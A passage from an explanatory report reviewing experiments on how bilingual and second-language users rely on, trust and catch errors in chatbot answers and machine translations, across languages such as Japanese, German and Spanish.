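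The effect of length is harder to extrapolate. A second-language reader can spend extra time on a two-line dialogue, which may be why the participants in the police experiment did well. A 500-word answer takes much more effort, and a tired reader may start to skim. Under the mental-load account, the disadvantage would then be larger than in the laboratory. But a long answer stays on the screen, so the user can reread it or translate the difficult parts, which the participants in several of these experiments could not do.

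Experiments also make people more suspicious than they would be in daily life. Participants who rate every headline know that some are false, and often many are. Users of a chatbot that is right 95% of the time have little reason to doubt any one answer, and they would soon find the chatbot useless if they rejected 30% or 40% of its correct answers.

Suppose Anna and Carla from the invented example both become more trusting, until they reject only 10% of correct answers. If their sensitivity stays the same, signal detection theory predicts that Anna will catch about 41% of the wrong answers and Carla about 22%. In 1,000 answers with 50 errors, Anna would miss about 30 and Carla about 39. Both would miss a much larger share of the errors than in the headline test, where Anna missed 30% of the false items and Carla 40%. A second-language reader's lower sensitivity would therefore still matter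 with an accurate chatbot, but a native speaker would also miss most of the errors she missed.

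## Experiments with bilingual users who rely on AI answers

The laboratory studies of second-language reading used no AI, but a few other experiments have given bilingual people text from a chatbot and recorded whether they relied on it. Rathi and colleagues found that Japanese–English bilinguals relied on an AI more in Japanese than in English, even when its wording expressed doubt. In *Mind the Gap!*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025) found that writers who first used a Spanish AI assistant then used an English one less. Neither experiment tested whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones.

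### Confident wrong answers in five languages

Rathi and colleagues first tested the models on 7,494 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the English exam on which Global MMLU is based, and on translations of those questions into French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. People had checked the Japanese machine translation, while the other three came straight from Google Translate. The researchers asked GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all from 2024, each question three times.

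Chatbots rarely express confidence or doubt unless asked to, so each prompt contained ten worked examples that paired an answer with a comment such as "It must be C" or "It could be D". Half the comments were confident and half doubtful, in random order. Three people per language then rated the certainty of GPT-4o's phrases from 1 to 7. Phrases rated 6 or 7 counted as strengtheners, those rated 1 or 2 as weakeners, and the rest as moderate. The raters agreed only fairly well, and least in Mandarin.

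When GPT-4o used a strengthener, its answer was wrong 11.26% of the time in English, 14.85% in Japanese, 15.42% in German, 15.97% in French and about 18% in Mandarin. Its error rate across all questions ranged from 19% in English to 24% in Mandarin, so its confident answers were somewhat more reliable than the rest. Both Llama models, however, were about as accurate with a weakener as with a strengthener.

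Llama's German results look like a technical fault. The smaller model got only 23% of the German questions right, which is no better than guessing. It did better in Japanese (31%), even though it officially supports German and not Japanese. GPT-4o got 78% of the same German questions right, so the translation can't be the cause. The cause may be the prompt format or how the researchers extracted the answers. Either way, the finding that 66% to 77% of Llama's confident German answers were wrong deserves little weight.

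### Hedging norms in different languages

Rathi and colleagues review linguistic studies in which English and French speakers mostly choose moderate expressions such as "I'm pretty sure", Japanese speakers routinely say "I think" or "maybe", and German and Mandarin speakers favour stronger wording. GPT-4o's answers followed this pattern. It used wording that weakened its claims in 59% of its Japanese answers, and wording that strengthened them in 42% of its English, 53% of its German and 80% of its Mandarin answers.

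If someone adds "I think" to most of her statements, including those she is sure of, people learn to ignore it. A rare hedge is more likely to work as a warning. A chatbot that hedges as often as speakers of each language do will sound modest in Japanese and confident in German, although GPT-4o was about equally accurate in both (77% in Japanese and 78% in German).

Translating a hedge word for word can change its strength. The raters classed the French and German phrases for "I think it is" as moderate, but the usual Japanese equivalent as a weakener. A developer who tuned a chatbot's hedging in English and then translated the phrases would not know how doubtful they sounded to Japanese readers.

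### Using the answer or looking it up

For the human half of the study, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual English speakers for each of French, German and Japanese. They excluded anyone who reported a proficiency level below C1. They left out Mandarin because the models had produced too few weakeners in it.

Each participant saw 30 trivia items in English and 30 in the other language, with the order of the languages chosen at random. An item might ask for the capital of Malawi and show the start of an AI's reply, "It is most likely", without the answer. The participant then chose either to use the AI's response or to look the answer up later. The items came from the 60 hardest geography questions on a trivia site, so most people would have had to rely on the reply's wording. In each language, five of the 30 replies began with a strengthener, five with a weakener, 15 with a moderate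 phrase and five with a plain phrase such as "The answer is".

Rathi and colleagues combined the two halves of the study in a measure they call overreliance risk:

overreliance risk = share of strongly worded answers people rely on × share of strongly worded answers that are wrong

| Language | Reliance on strengtheners | GPT-4o wrong when using one | Overreliance risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.34% | 11.26% | 7.47% |
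| French | 54.54% | 15.97% | 8.71% |
| German | 61.90% | 15.42% | 9.55% |
| Japanese | 78.91% | 14.85% | 11.72% |

Out of 1,000 strongly worded answers in Japanese, GPT-4o would get about 149 wrong, and people would rely on 117 of those. In English, they would rely on 75 wrong answers per 1,000, so the risk in Japanese is nearly 1.6 times as high.

Part of that ratio may come from comparing different people, because the English figure is an average over all three groups, while the Japanese figure comes only from the Japanese–English bilinguals. Reliance on strengtheners was also 12 points lower in French than the English average, but the French–English bilinguals responded to French and English markers in much the same way, so that group was probably warier than the others in both languages.

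Comparing each group's reliance across its two languages avoids the problem, and the Japanese result still holds. The Japanese–English bilinguals relied more on strengtheners, moderate phrases and weakeners in Japanese than in English. The German–English bilinguals relied less on strengtheners in German than in English. Both results make sense if people adjust to the habits of each language, giving more weight to strong wording where it is rare and less to hedges where they are common.

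The extra reliance on Japanese weakeners also has a simpler explanation, because the English and Japanese phrases were not translations of each other. GPT-4o's most frequent English weakeners included "It could be" and "It might be", while the most frequent Japanese one meant "I think it's". Readers of any language might reasonably rely more on "I think it's Lilongwe" than on "It could be Lilongwe". If the trivia items used similar phrases, some of the extra reliance was a response to firmer wording. This doesn't explain the extra reliance on Japanese strengtheners.

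### How often users see a confident answer

Overreliance risk covers only strongly worded answers, which are more common in some languages than in others. Since 59% of GPT-4o's Japanese answers contained a weakener, at most 41% can have contained a strengthener. Multiplying the risk by the share of answers with a strengthener gives the chance that an answer is strongly worded, wrong and relied on. The last column of the table shows this figure, calculated here from Rathi and colleagues' published numbers because they don't report it.

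| Language | Answers with a strengthener | Overreliance risk | Strongly worded, wrong and relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42% | 7.47% | 3.1% |
| German | 53% | 9.55% | 5.1% |
| Japanese | at most 41% | 11.72% | at most 4.8% |

German now ranks worst because GPT-4o wrote fewer confident answers in Japanese, though each of those is more dangerous than a confident German one. Rathi and colleagues argue that Japanese speakers' greater reliance cancels out the benefit of the extra hedges. That depends on the share of Japanese answers that were strengtheners, which the paper shows only in a chart. If it was less than about 27%, the last figure would be lower for Japanese than for English.

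The order is also uncertain because GPT-4o often failed to follow the format and wrote no marker. It produced one in only 29% of its English answers, 55% of its German ones and 77% of its Japanese ones, and the researchers dropped the rest. Counting the dropped answers changes the last column to 0.9% for English, 2.8% for German and at most 3.7% for Japanese, so Japanese could again be the worst.

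English looks safe in this version mainly because the count left out most of the English answers. Those answers may have been the riskiest, since people relied even more on plain replies than on replies with strengtheners. The published figures don't allow a full count, which would include the wrong answers that people relied on in every style, from plain to doubtful. The plain replies may be the most relevant part of the experiment for everyday chatbots, which seldom hedge. When replies were plain, the French–English and German–English bilinguals relied on the AI slightly less in French and German than in English.

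### Limits of the trivia experiment

The two numbers used to calculate overreliance risk come from different sets of questions. People made their choices on geography questions, while GPT-4o made its errors on exam questions in dozens of subjects. If GPT-4o's confident answers about capital cities were wrong only 2% of the time, the risk in Japanese for such questions would be 1.6% instead of 11.7%. For a subject such as law, the model's error rate might be higher, but people might also be quicker to look things up.

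Since the participants never saw an answer, they couldn't rely less on the wrong ones. Multiplying reliance by the error rate assumes that people accept wrong answers as often as right ones, which means their sensitivity to errors is zero. This may be nearly true for obscure trivia, but someone who reads that the capital of Malawi is Nairobi may remember that Nairobi is in Kenya. The experiment measures how people respond to signs of confidence, which is only one step in catching an error.

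In a preregistered experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that an explanation made people rely more on an AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the AI gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. These features may help some readers more than others, because an intermediate language learner can be impressed by a long explanation without understanding it well enough to notice a contradiction.

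Rathi and colleagues' participants had advanced (C1) proficiency and would know what "might" means, so the experiment can't show whether weaker readers overlook hedges, as some linguists suspect. The numbers are also less precise than their two decimal places suggest. Each reliance figure for a language other than English is based on five strengtheners and about 225 choices (45 people making five each), so one odd phrase could shift it by several points.

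It is also hard to separate the effect of a particular language from the effect of reading in a first language. Rathi and colleagues set out to study native speakers, so most of the Japanese group probably read Japanese as a first language and English as a second. They may have relied more on the AI in Japanese because of how Japanese expresses doubt, or because people are more trusting in their first language. The second explanation is less likely because the other two groups showed no such increase in French or German. Still, Japanese is much further from English than German is, so the Japanese group may have found English harder. It would help to repeat the test with native English speakers who have learned Japanese to C1. The cause would probably be the language if they too relied more on the AI in Japanese, and the comfort of reading a first language if they relied more on it in English.

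The error rates are also out of date, because the best models now get far fewer translated exam questions wrong. The reliance rates may stay accurate for longer, because they depend on how people read a phrase rather than on which model wrote it.

### Carrying trust from one language to another

People who use a chatbot in two languages may form one opinion of it and apply it to both. Economists say that people show choice independence when their experience of one task doesn't affect their choices in an unrelated one. Biswas and colleagues tested whether this holds across languages in a study of 32 bilingual people with writing-related jobs, such as teaching, journalism and translation. Half were native English speakers and half were native Spanish speakers.

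Each person used a small Llama 3.1 model to help write two advertisements for the World Wildlife Fund, one in English and one in Spanish, and could earn a bonus if the advertisements were persuasive. Sixteen people began in English and 16 in Spanish. In the researchers' benchmark tests, the model was worse in Spanish than in English at following instructions and on a persuasion task, but equally good at paraphrasing.

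The writers who began in English used the assistant's main drafting feature 28 times for their English advertisements. Those who began with the Spanish assistant used it 10 times for theirs (p = 0.04), although both groups had the same English assistant. In Spanish, the writers who began in English used the feature more than those who began in Spanish (p = 0.017). Biswas and colleagues conclude that the writers judged the assistant in one language by its performance in the other.

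A few keen AI users in one group could also explain the results. The group that began in English used the feature more in both languages than the group that began in Spanish, and each group had only 16 people. The two significant results come from comparing the same two groups, so they don't confirm each other. Data on how much each writer used AI before the experiment would have helped.

Biswas and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that also found that people generalise from an AI's mistakes. After seeing an AI make a systematic error on one prediction task, people handed fewer decisions to it on a second task, where its predictions were as good as possible. In the writing experiment, by contrast, no advertisement was right or wrong, so using the assistant less was not necessarily a mistake. The order in which the writers had used the two languages made no difference to how much of £1.50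 other people chose to donate after reading the advertisements.

For factual questions, users who carry their trust in a chatbot from one language to another can be harmed whichever language they start in. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 4% of the time in English and 20% of the time in a user's first language. If she starts in her first language, she may learn to check everything, then waste time checking correct English answers or stop using the chatbot altogether. If she starts in English, she may learn to check only one answer in ten. At that rate, she would catch about two of the 20 errors in 100 first-language answers, even if her checks never failed. A user who averaged her experience of both languages would expect errors 12% of the time, overestimating the error rate in English and underestimating it in her first language.

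Users can correct their expectations of an AI only if they find out which of its answers were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the always-right AI 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, the always-wrong AI persuaded participants 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the always-right one, and the researchers found no benefit from a good record. Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors.

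If the same holds for bilingual users, they will lose trust in the chatbot mainly in the language where they notice its errors. That may be the language they read best, even if the chatbot makes no more errors in it. A Turkish speaker who notices clumsy or false sentences in Turkish but misses similar ones in English could conclude that the chatbot is better in English. *When AI feels more human* (Armagan-Bogatekin, 2026) reports interviews with 33 Turkish–English bilinguals after they had used ChatGPT in both languages. They generally found it more efficient and intelligent in English, though they felt closer to it in Turkish. They may well have been right about English, since models have long done worse in Turkish. But missing errors in English would leave the same impression, and interviews can't separate these two explanations.

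Outside the laboratory, feedback is often slow. The imaginary applicant in Dublin would not learn that Tara had misled her until the department refused her application. By then she might have asked Tara many more questions in both languages.

### Wrong answers given to native and second-language users

No published experiment appears to have given native and second-language users the same chatbot answers, with some made wrong at random, and counted how many right and wrong answers each group accepted. Such an experiment would test whether second-language users miss more errors.

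The closest experiment, *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025), tested online learners using a chatbot that taught introductory statistics, with factual errors planted in its answers. The 177 participants had an online textbook and a search engine, and could earn a small bonus by using a button under each answer to report problems. Even so, they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Participants who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the related practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those who didn't.

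Non-native English speakers were less likely to report the chatbot's errors, according to the university's summary, *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025). This is the most direct sign so far that second-language users catch fewer of a chatbot's mistakes. The summary doesn't give the size of the difference or the participants' level of English. The language groups may also have differed in other ways, such as schooling or experience with chatbots, and people with less chatbot experience reported fewer errors.

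A learner who doubts her English may suspect a mistake but not report it because she blames her own reading. Someone who fully believes the false answer should do worse on the practice problems. Yet the summary lists larger drops in scores for women and people with little prior knowledge of statistics, not for non-native speakers. The non-native speakers may have noticed more errors than they reported, or the difference in their scores may have been too small to detect.

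Shorter answers might especially help second-language users, who would have less to read. In a follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that a less wordy chatbot made it easier for learners to detect errors of logic but didn't lead them to consult other sources more often. A chatbot that always expressed uncertainty made people adopt fewer wrong answers, but its effect on learning was mixed.

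People can also make up for weak reading by checking more. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, measured checking directly in an experiment with 199 people but did not compare languages. Each person answered six factual questions with a chatbot that was right on a random three and wrong on the rest, while a browser extension recorded the web pages they visited. Whether people checked depended mostly on their existing attitudes, such as their trust in chatbots, and little on the answer itself. Some checked everything and others nothing. If second-language users are more often among those who check everything, they could accept fewer wrong answers than native speakers. However, people who searched the web did not tend to be more accurate, while those who consulted another AI did.

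Yazan and colleagues also varied the chatbot's manner, and people agreed with its wrong answers more often when it was warm than when it was neutral. Across three experiments, Saile and Hüttl-Maack (2026), in *Beyond Words*, found that people who chatted with a customer-service chatbot in a learned foreign language felt more social presence and were more satisfied with the conversation than those who used their native language. If social presence has the same effect as warmth, second-language users could accept more errors for reasons unrelated to how well they read. But Armagan-Bogatekin's interviewees felt closer to ChatGPT in their first language, especially those with weaker English, so people could instead accept more errors in their first language.

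## A museum experiment on who notices translation errors

In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025), Xiao, Zhang and colleagues found that how well people catch errors in a machine translation depends on how well they know the original language. They showed 452 museum visitors short Spanish messages with English translations, some of them wrong. Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed every kind of error. Those with some Spanish noticed only errors that made the English read oddly, and those with no Spanish did not reliably notice any.

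### Why translation makes a clear test

Readers who know both languages can check a translation against the original, while readers who know only the language of the translation have to go by how it sounds. Both groups can notice fluency errors (bad wording), but only bilingual readers can reliably notice adequacy errors (changed meaning). Giving both groups the same translations therefore shows how much catching errors depends on knowing the original language.

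Modern systems make few fluency errors. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (Xu, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) collected 250 English texts that translation systems handle badly, many of them about law. Google Translate and two Google language models translated the texts into four languages, and another model classified the errors. About 90% concerned terminology or accuracy, and 10% fluency or style. Human annotators found a similar pattern in *LQM* (2026), which tested six language models on Arabic dialects. Mistranslations made up 60% of the errors and grammar mistakes 5%.

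Readers who can't see the original judge a translation mostly by its fluency. In *Machine Translation Believability* (Martindale, Duh and Carpuat, 2021), 63 professional translators rated machine translations of TED talks from Arabic, Farsi and Korean. They first saw only the English and rated how well each passage read (fluency) and how likely it was to match the original's meaning (believability). Then they saw the original and rated how well the meaning actually matched (adequacy). Believability correlated at 0.94 with fluency and at 0.73 with adequacy.

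The second correlation is still high, so readers could judge the translations fairly well without the original. When the older systems in this study got the meaning wrong, they often produced nonsense, which can alert readers to the error. But about 22% of the inadequate translations were believable. For example, one speaker said that his film "Sputnik" survived a fire because it was downtown, and a system translated this as saying that "putnik" was an interactive film. As systems become more fluent, a smaller share of their errors will probably be obvious nonsense.

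A believable mistranslation can do serious harm. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" post as "attack them". Martindale and colleagues note that the officers did not consult an Arabic speaker first.

### Retracing a visitor's steps

Xiao and colleagues ran their experiment at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington. Participants helped a fictional Spanish speaker who had lost something in the building. In each of four trials, they read a Spanish message describing a place she had been and its English translation. They rated the translation as correct, unclear or problematic, chose which of two pictures matched the Spanish message, and said how confident they were. They then learned whether they had chosen the right picture.

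The first and fourth translations were correct, and the second and third contained errors. The researchers randomly assigned each visitor to one of three types of error. The table gives an example of each type, with an accurate translation added for this report.

| Type of error | Spanish message | Accurate translation | Translation shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency error, harmless | Miré un instrumento de cuerda en una vitrina. | I looked at a string instrument in a display case. | Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase. |
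| Adequacy error, harmless | Subí al tercer piso. | I went up to the third floor. | Take it to the third floor. |
| Adequacy error, misleading | Había varias pantallas chicas. | There were several small screens. | There were several girls in glasses. |

The last error is easy to miss because "chicas" can mean either "small" or "girls". The right picture showed a display of framed screens, but a visitor who trusted the English translation would choose the picture of an audience watching a smiling girl in glasses on a large screen.

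The researchers also made this mistranslation harmless by changing the pictures. In that version, the correct picture showed a globe with screens featuring women in glasses, so both the Spanish and the English led to it. This let them vary the consequences of an error without changing the error.

### Who noticed and who was misled

Visitors rated their own Spanish. In the table's columns on noticing, "yes" means that a group rated translations with that type of error significantly worse than correct ones. In the last column, it means the group chose the right picture significantly less often.

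| Spanish proficiency | Visitors | Noticed fluency errors | Noticed adequacy errors | Misled by misleading errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | No | No | Yes |
| Some | 353 | Yes | No | Yes |
| High | 36 | Yes | Yes | No |

In the researchers' statistical model, the misleading errors cut the odds of choosing the right picture to roughly a ninth. Someone who would otherwise have chosen correctly 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1) would choose correctly about half the time.

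The type of error did not significantly affect confidence, so there is no sign that people felt less sure when a translation was misleading them. Visitors who knew more Spanish were generally more confident.

Most surprisingly, visitors who didn't know Spanish did not reliably notice the fluency errors, such as "the children's bros" instead of "the children's books". Native English speakers had spotted these errors in earlier checks using the English alone. The visitors may have seen that the English was odd but not felt able to call the translation wrong, since the Spanish might have been odd too. The earlier checks had asked about fluency, which anyone who reads English can judge.

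### Trusting a translation or having nothing else to go on

Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who didn't know Spanish relied on bad translations because they had no good way to assess them, not because they were confident the translations were right. The ratings support this, since people who knew less Spanish were less confident in their choices and generally rated the translations lower. They don't seem to have been more trusting than the others. In signal detection terms, they had low sensitivity but no special tendency to believe the translations.

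Visitors who knew less Spanish seem to have had a strategy for judging the translations. When the researchers asked about it, these visitors were more likely to say they had compared the English with the Spanish, which works badly for someone who can't read one of the two texts. Visitors who had seen misleading errors also reported making this comparison more often.

Participants also had to pick one of two pictures and could not ask for a better translation. It made sense to follow the English translation as long as it was more likely to point to the right picture than the wrong one. Someone who thought the translation had a 60% chance of being right would therefore choose the same picture as someone who was certain of it, so the choices are weak evidence of how much participants trusted the translation.

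*Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment from the same university. The researchers gave 45 people 16 passages of spoken French with machine translations into English. Participants could replace any translated sentence with a professional translation before a program used the English text to answer a question. They earned points if the program answered correctly, but fewer the more sentences they had replaced, and lost points if it answered wrongly.

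People with intermediate or fluent French got better at choosing which sentences to replace. The 13 people with basic French did not, and tended to replace more sentences to avoid the penalty. This fits Xiao and colleagues' account, because people who couldn't judge a translation paid for a better one when they had the chance. People most readily learned cues such as incomplete or unnatural English, and had the most trouble learning which topics the system translated badly.

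The comparison between the groups is partly circular, though, because Han and colleagues sorted people both by how much French they reported knowing and by how well they rated translations in a separate task. A group selected partly for its skill at judging translations will tend to judge them better.

### Small groups and few examples

The museum study's main result, that people who knew no Spanish noticed no errors, comes from a small group. Each visitor saw only one type of error, so if random assignment divided the 63 people evenly, about 21 saw fluency errors, giving 42 ratings. If the group had doubted 10% of the correct translations and 20% of those with fluency errors, they would have been noticing some of the errors, but a simple test would give a p-value of around 0.1, which is not significant. The researchers' correction for several comparisons made significance even harder to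 reach.

The group with some Spanish was more than five times as large, so the test could detect a much smaller effect in it. This could explain why only that group appeared to notice fluency errors. The group was also very mixed, since "some" Spanish can mean anything from a few words to years of study.

Only about 12 people with high proficiency saw the misleading errors, so the test would probably have missed a drop in their accuracy from 95% to 85%. The result therefore doesn't show that fluent readers are immune to these errors. However, the effect of misleading errors on accuracy depended significantly on proficiency, which is better evidence of a real difference than a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another.

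The experiment used only four translations for each type of error, and some don't fit their labels well. "I wrote my thoughts on the sticky book" counts as a fluency error, but it also changes the meaning, because the original said that she wrote her thoughts about the book on a sticky note. One harmless adequacy error, "a little baby", is hardly an error because it omits only that the baby is a girl, so people with some Spanish might understandably have accepted it.

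The setting could have biased the results in either direction. Visitors had nothing at stake in finding the lost item, so they may have been less careful than they would be with a medical form. But people who visit a language museum and volunteer for a study probably look at translations more closely than most people do. Half of the translations were wrong, which probably also made visitors more suspicious than ordinary users.

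### Losing trust after a clumsy translation

The museum study builds on an online survey from 2018, when machine translation was much less fluent. In *Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018), 89 people in the United States read five machine translations of news passages and rated their trust in the system. After each one, they saw a human translation and could revise their ratings. Everyone read the same machine translations except for the fourth, which was good for 29 people, clumsy for 32, and fluent but misleading for 28.

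Average trust fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the clumsy translation, then recovered as soon as people saw another good one. After the misleading translation it fell by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the group that saw a good translation. Seeing the correct meaning in the human version made no difference to people's trust in the misleading translation, which averaged 3.00 before and 3.11 afterwards.

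This could mean that readers care more about style than accuracy, but the survey can't establish that. Martindale and Carpuat used one example of each error and did not check whether people noticed that the human translation contradicted the machine's. The clumsy translation was also fairly inaccurate, and half the readers who had understood all the good translations misunderstood it. Of the people who saw the misleading translation, 57% had started with a positive view of machine translation, compared with 31% of those who saw the clumsy one, so the first group may have been more forgiving.

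In the museum, misleading errors did reduce trust in the translator. Xiao and colleagues asked visitors to rate, from 1 to 5, how willing they would be to use it again. The average was 3.00 after harmless adequacy errors, 2.90 after misleading ones and 2.81 after fluency errors. The two lower averages differed significantly from the first, but not from each other. Visitors probably gave lower ratings after misleading errors because they had just learned that they had chosen the wrong picture, whereas the readers in 2018 had to work out for themselves that the translation had misled them.

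The fluency errors lowered willingness at least as much, although they did not stop people from choosing the right picture. Willingness did not differ significantly by level of Spanish. The researchers suggest that errors led people to reconsider using the tool, but the differences are at most a fifth of a point. No group saw only correct translations, so the study can't show how much trust people lost overall.

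### From translations to chatbot answers

Fluent errors are also hard to notice in conversation. Robertson and Díaz (2022), in *Understanding and Being Understood*, had pairs of people role-play 19 text chats through Google Translate, with one person writing in English and the other in Spanish, Farsi, Igbo or Tagalog. Participants took smooth sentences and a natural flow as signs that the translation was accurate. In one chat, a parent told a prospective nanny that a child had a cashew allergy and asked whether he had experience with allergies. The nanny understood from the Igbo translation that the child was stubborn, and replied that he could handle the children. The parent took this as an answer about the allergy. Until he saw the transcript, the nanny said he had understood everything.

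Chatbot users face a similar problem. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators were worse at recognising chatbots' errors when the answers were more fluent and plausible. Tara's sentence about Irish citizenship resembles a misleading adequacy error, because it reads well and leads to the wrong decision. If users mark a chatbot down mainly for clumsy wording, they may abandon one that gives accurate answers in awkward Icelandic and keep using one that gives wrong answers in fluent English.

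The main difference is that a chatbot's answer usually has no original to check it against. Knowing Spanish helped museum visitors catch errors because the correct message was on the screen in Spanish. A bilingual immigrant who asks Tara about citizenship sees only the answer, so knowing two languages won't be enough for her to catch a mistake. The museum result applies more directly when someone gives a chatbot a document to translate or summarise. They can check the chatbot's version of the tax office's letter, for example, only if they can read the original, just as visitors needed Spanish to check the translation.

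The experiment also doesn't show whether people miss more errors when the answer is in their weaker language, which is the main concern for second-language chatbot users. It compared visitors by how well they knew the language of the original, and 406 of the 452 had a high level of English, the language of the translation. The 46 visitors with only some English could have provided a first indication, but Xiao and colleagues adjusted for English proficiency in their analysis without reporting how well this group caught the errors.

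## Evidence from everyday use and from audits of deployed chatbots

Unlike the visitors in the museum experiment, who were asked to judge each translation, chatbot users decide for themselves whether to question an answer. Records of their conversations show how often they do, and audits, in which testers question chatbots and mark the replies, measure how often the answers are wrong. In one study of news readers, immigrants were more likely than locals to pass on practical advice from a chatbot. In a 2024 test, AI models gave more wrong answers about the US election in Spanish than in English. Neither study documented a case of someone believing a wrong answer and being harmed as a result.

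### Immigrants and locals reading the same news

In *The News Says, the Bot Says*, Zhang, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) asked 144 people in Virginia to read four English news articles about housing with the help of Microsoft's Copilot. Forty-eight were native English speakers who had grown up in the area, 48 were immigrants from China and 48 were immigrants from Vietnam. The immigrants had lived in the United States for five to six years on average and rated their spoken English as "limited working proficiency". Everyone had a degree, so a lack of higher education can't explain the differences between the groups.

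Participants could ask Copilot anything, in any language, or ignore it. The immigrants wrote about half of their questions in Mandarin or Vietnamese. The table shows how many questions of each type the immigrants asked compared with the locals, adjusted for age, gender, interest in housing, experience with chatbots and the total number of questions.

| Type of question | Example | Chinese immigrants | Vietnamese immigrants |
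|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a word | What does "slump" mean? | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Summary | What is the main idea of this article? | 103% more | 63% more |
| Explanations in the article | Why has rent gone up? | No clear difference | 36% fewer |
| Related facts from elsewhere | Which US cities have rent control? | 60% fewer | 50% fewer |
| Wider effects | Does the new law favour owners or renters? | 75% fewer | 80% fewer |
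| Practical advice | How can I find a cheap apartment? | 93% more | 145% more |
| Correcting a misunderstanding | I asked about mortgage rates, not savings rates | 126% more | 76% more |

Zhang and colleagues regard the questions about related facts and wider effects as a sign of critical thinking, because readers can use them to test an article's claims. They worry that immigrants, who asked fewer such questions, would be more exposed to misleading news. But Copilot answered these questions. A local who asks Copilot for rent figures to compare with an article is trusting those figures, so the difference between locals and immigrants is weak evidence about who would catch the chatbot's own mistakes.

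Immigrants told Copilot that it had misunderstood them roughly twice as often as locals did. One Vietnamese reader had to explain that the question was about the United States ("Hoa Kỳ") and not Mỹ Đình, a place in Vietnam. The immigrants noticed these errors, but they may also have had more errors to notice, if Copilot was weaker in Mandarin and Vietnamese or if their English questions were harder to follow. Users also know what they meant to ask, which makes a misunderstanding unusually easy to catch but doesn't help them spot a false statement about rental law.

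### Passing on a chatbot's advice

After reading, participants retold each story for someone with a background like their own, without access to the articles or the chat. The immigrants wrote about nine in ten of these retellings in their first language. The researchers classified the facts, causes and suggested actions in each retelling as coming from the article, from Copilot or from neither.

Among people who suggested an action, the odds that the suggestion came from Copilot were 9.3 times as high for Chinese immigrants as for locals, and 51 times as high for Vietnamese immigrants. The paper describes these results as increases of 834% and 4,969%, which makes the immigrants sound nine or fifty times as likely to use Copilot's advice. Odds work differently from probabilities:

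odds = probability / (1 − probability)

Suppose 30% of the locals took their suggestions from Copilot, which is odds of 0.43. Multiplying those odds by 9.3 gives odds of 4, or a probability of 80%, and multiplying them by 51 gives odds of about 22, or 96%. The immigrants would then be about three times as likely as the locals to pass on Copilot's advice.

The estimates are also imprecise because they come from comparisons of only 69 and 51 people. The 95% confidence intervals run from 2.2 to 40 for the Chinese group and from 4.3 to 597 for the Vietnamese group. At the lower ends, the probabilities in the example would be 48% and 65%. The immigrants in this study probably used more of Copilot's advice, but the intervals are too wide to show how much more.

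The researchers' method of tracing content probably exaggerates how much immigrants relied on Copilot. If a statement appeared in both the article and Copilot's replies, they counted it as coming from Copilot. Someone who asked for a summary would often get the article's own explanations back, and repeating them would count as relying on Copilot even if she had also read the article carefully. Since immigrants asked for more summaries, this may partly explain why the odds of taking a cause from Copilot were 24 times as high for Chinese immigrants as for locals. The problem matters less for practical suggestions, many of which went beyond the articles.

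Using a chatbot's advice is overreliance only if the advice is wrong, and the study did not measure whether Copilot's answers were right. It also can't separate the effect of language from that of local knowledge. The locals had lived in Virginia for most of their lives, so they may have had experience of renting to draw on. A newcomer from London would read the articles easily and might still ask Copilot how to find a cheap apartment. Adding a group of immigrants who grew up speaking English would show how much of the difference comes from language.

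The immigrants rated the reading session as more valuable than the locals did (5.3 versus 4.9 on a seven-point scale) and found it no harder. These ratings are encouraging if Copilot's advice was sound, but if it was wrong, the immigrants would have had little reason to suspect a problem. Some of the errors would then have reached other people in Mandarin or Vietnamese, without the English article or the chat to check them against.

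### How often people question an answer

Larger collections of conversations show how people react to chatbots outside experiments. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 368,644 exchanges in which a chatbot made a claim or recommendation the user could check and the user replied. The conversations date from 2025 or earlier, and users either shared them publicly or agreed to let researchers study them. Most are with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok or Perplexity.

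A language model classified users' replies as "checking" if they asked for evidence or confirmation, such as "What is your source?", and as "challenging" if they disputed the answer or offered a correction. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers and carried on without objection after the rest.

Biswas and Lin did not assess which answers were wrong, so this figure is not the share of errors that users caught. Some users who carried on may have looked the claim up in another tab, and others who asked "Are you sure?" were only asking the same chatbot again. In a sample of the model's labels, one reviewer agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model had missed.

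Biswas and Lin included only conversations in English. Many of the users may have been writing in a second language, but the data don't identify them, so Biswas and Lin could not compare language groups. A future comparison would have to separate questions about what an answer means from questions about whether it is true. A learner who asks what "reckonable" means is trying to understand the answer, and counting her question as a check would make her look more sceptical than she is.

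Users were only slightly more likely to check answers that expressed uncertainty. The ratio of checks to acceptances was about 10% higher for these answers than for others of similar length, on similar topics and from the same model. This evidence is weaker than an experiment's, because chatbots may hedge more on questions that users would have checked anyway. Still, it suggests that most hedges get no visible reaction, even from people who write to chatbots in English.

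### What predicts whether a person checks

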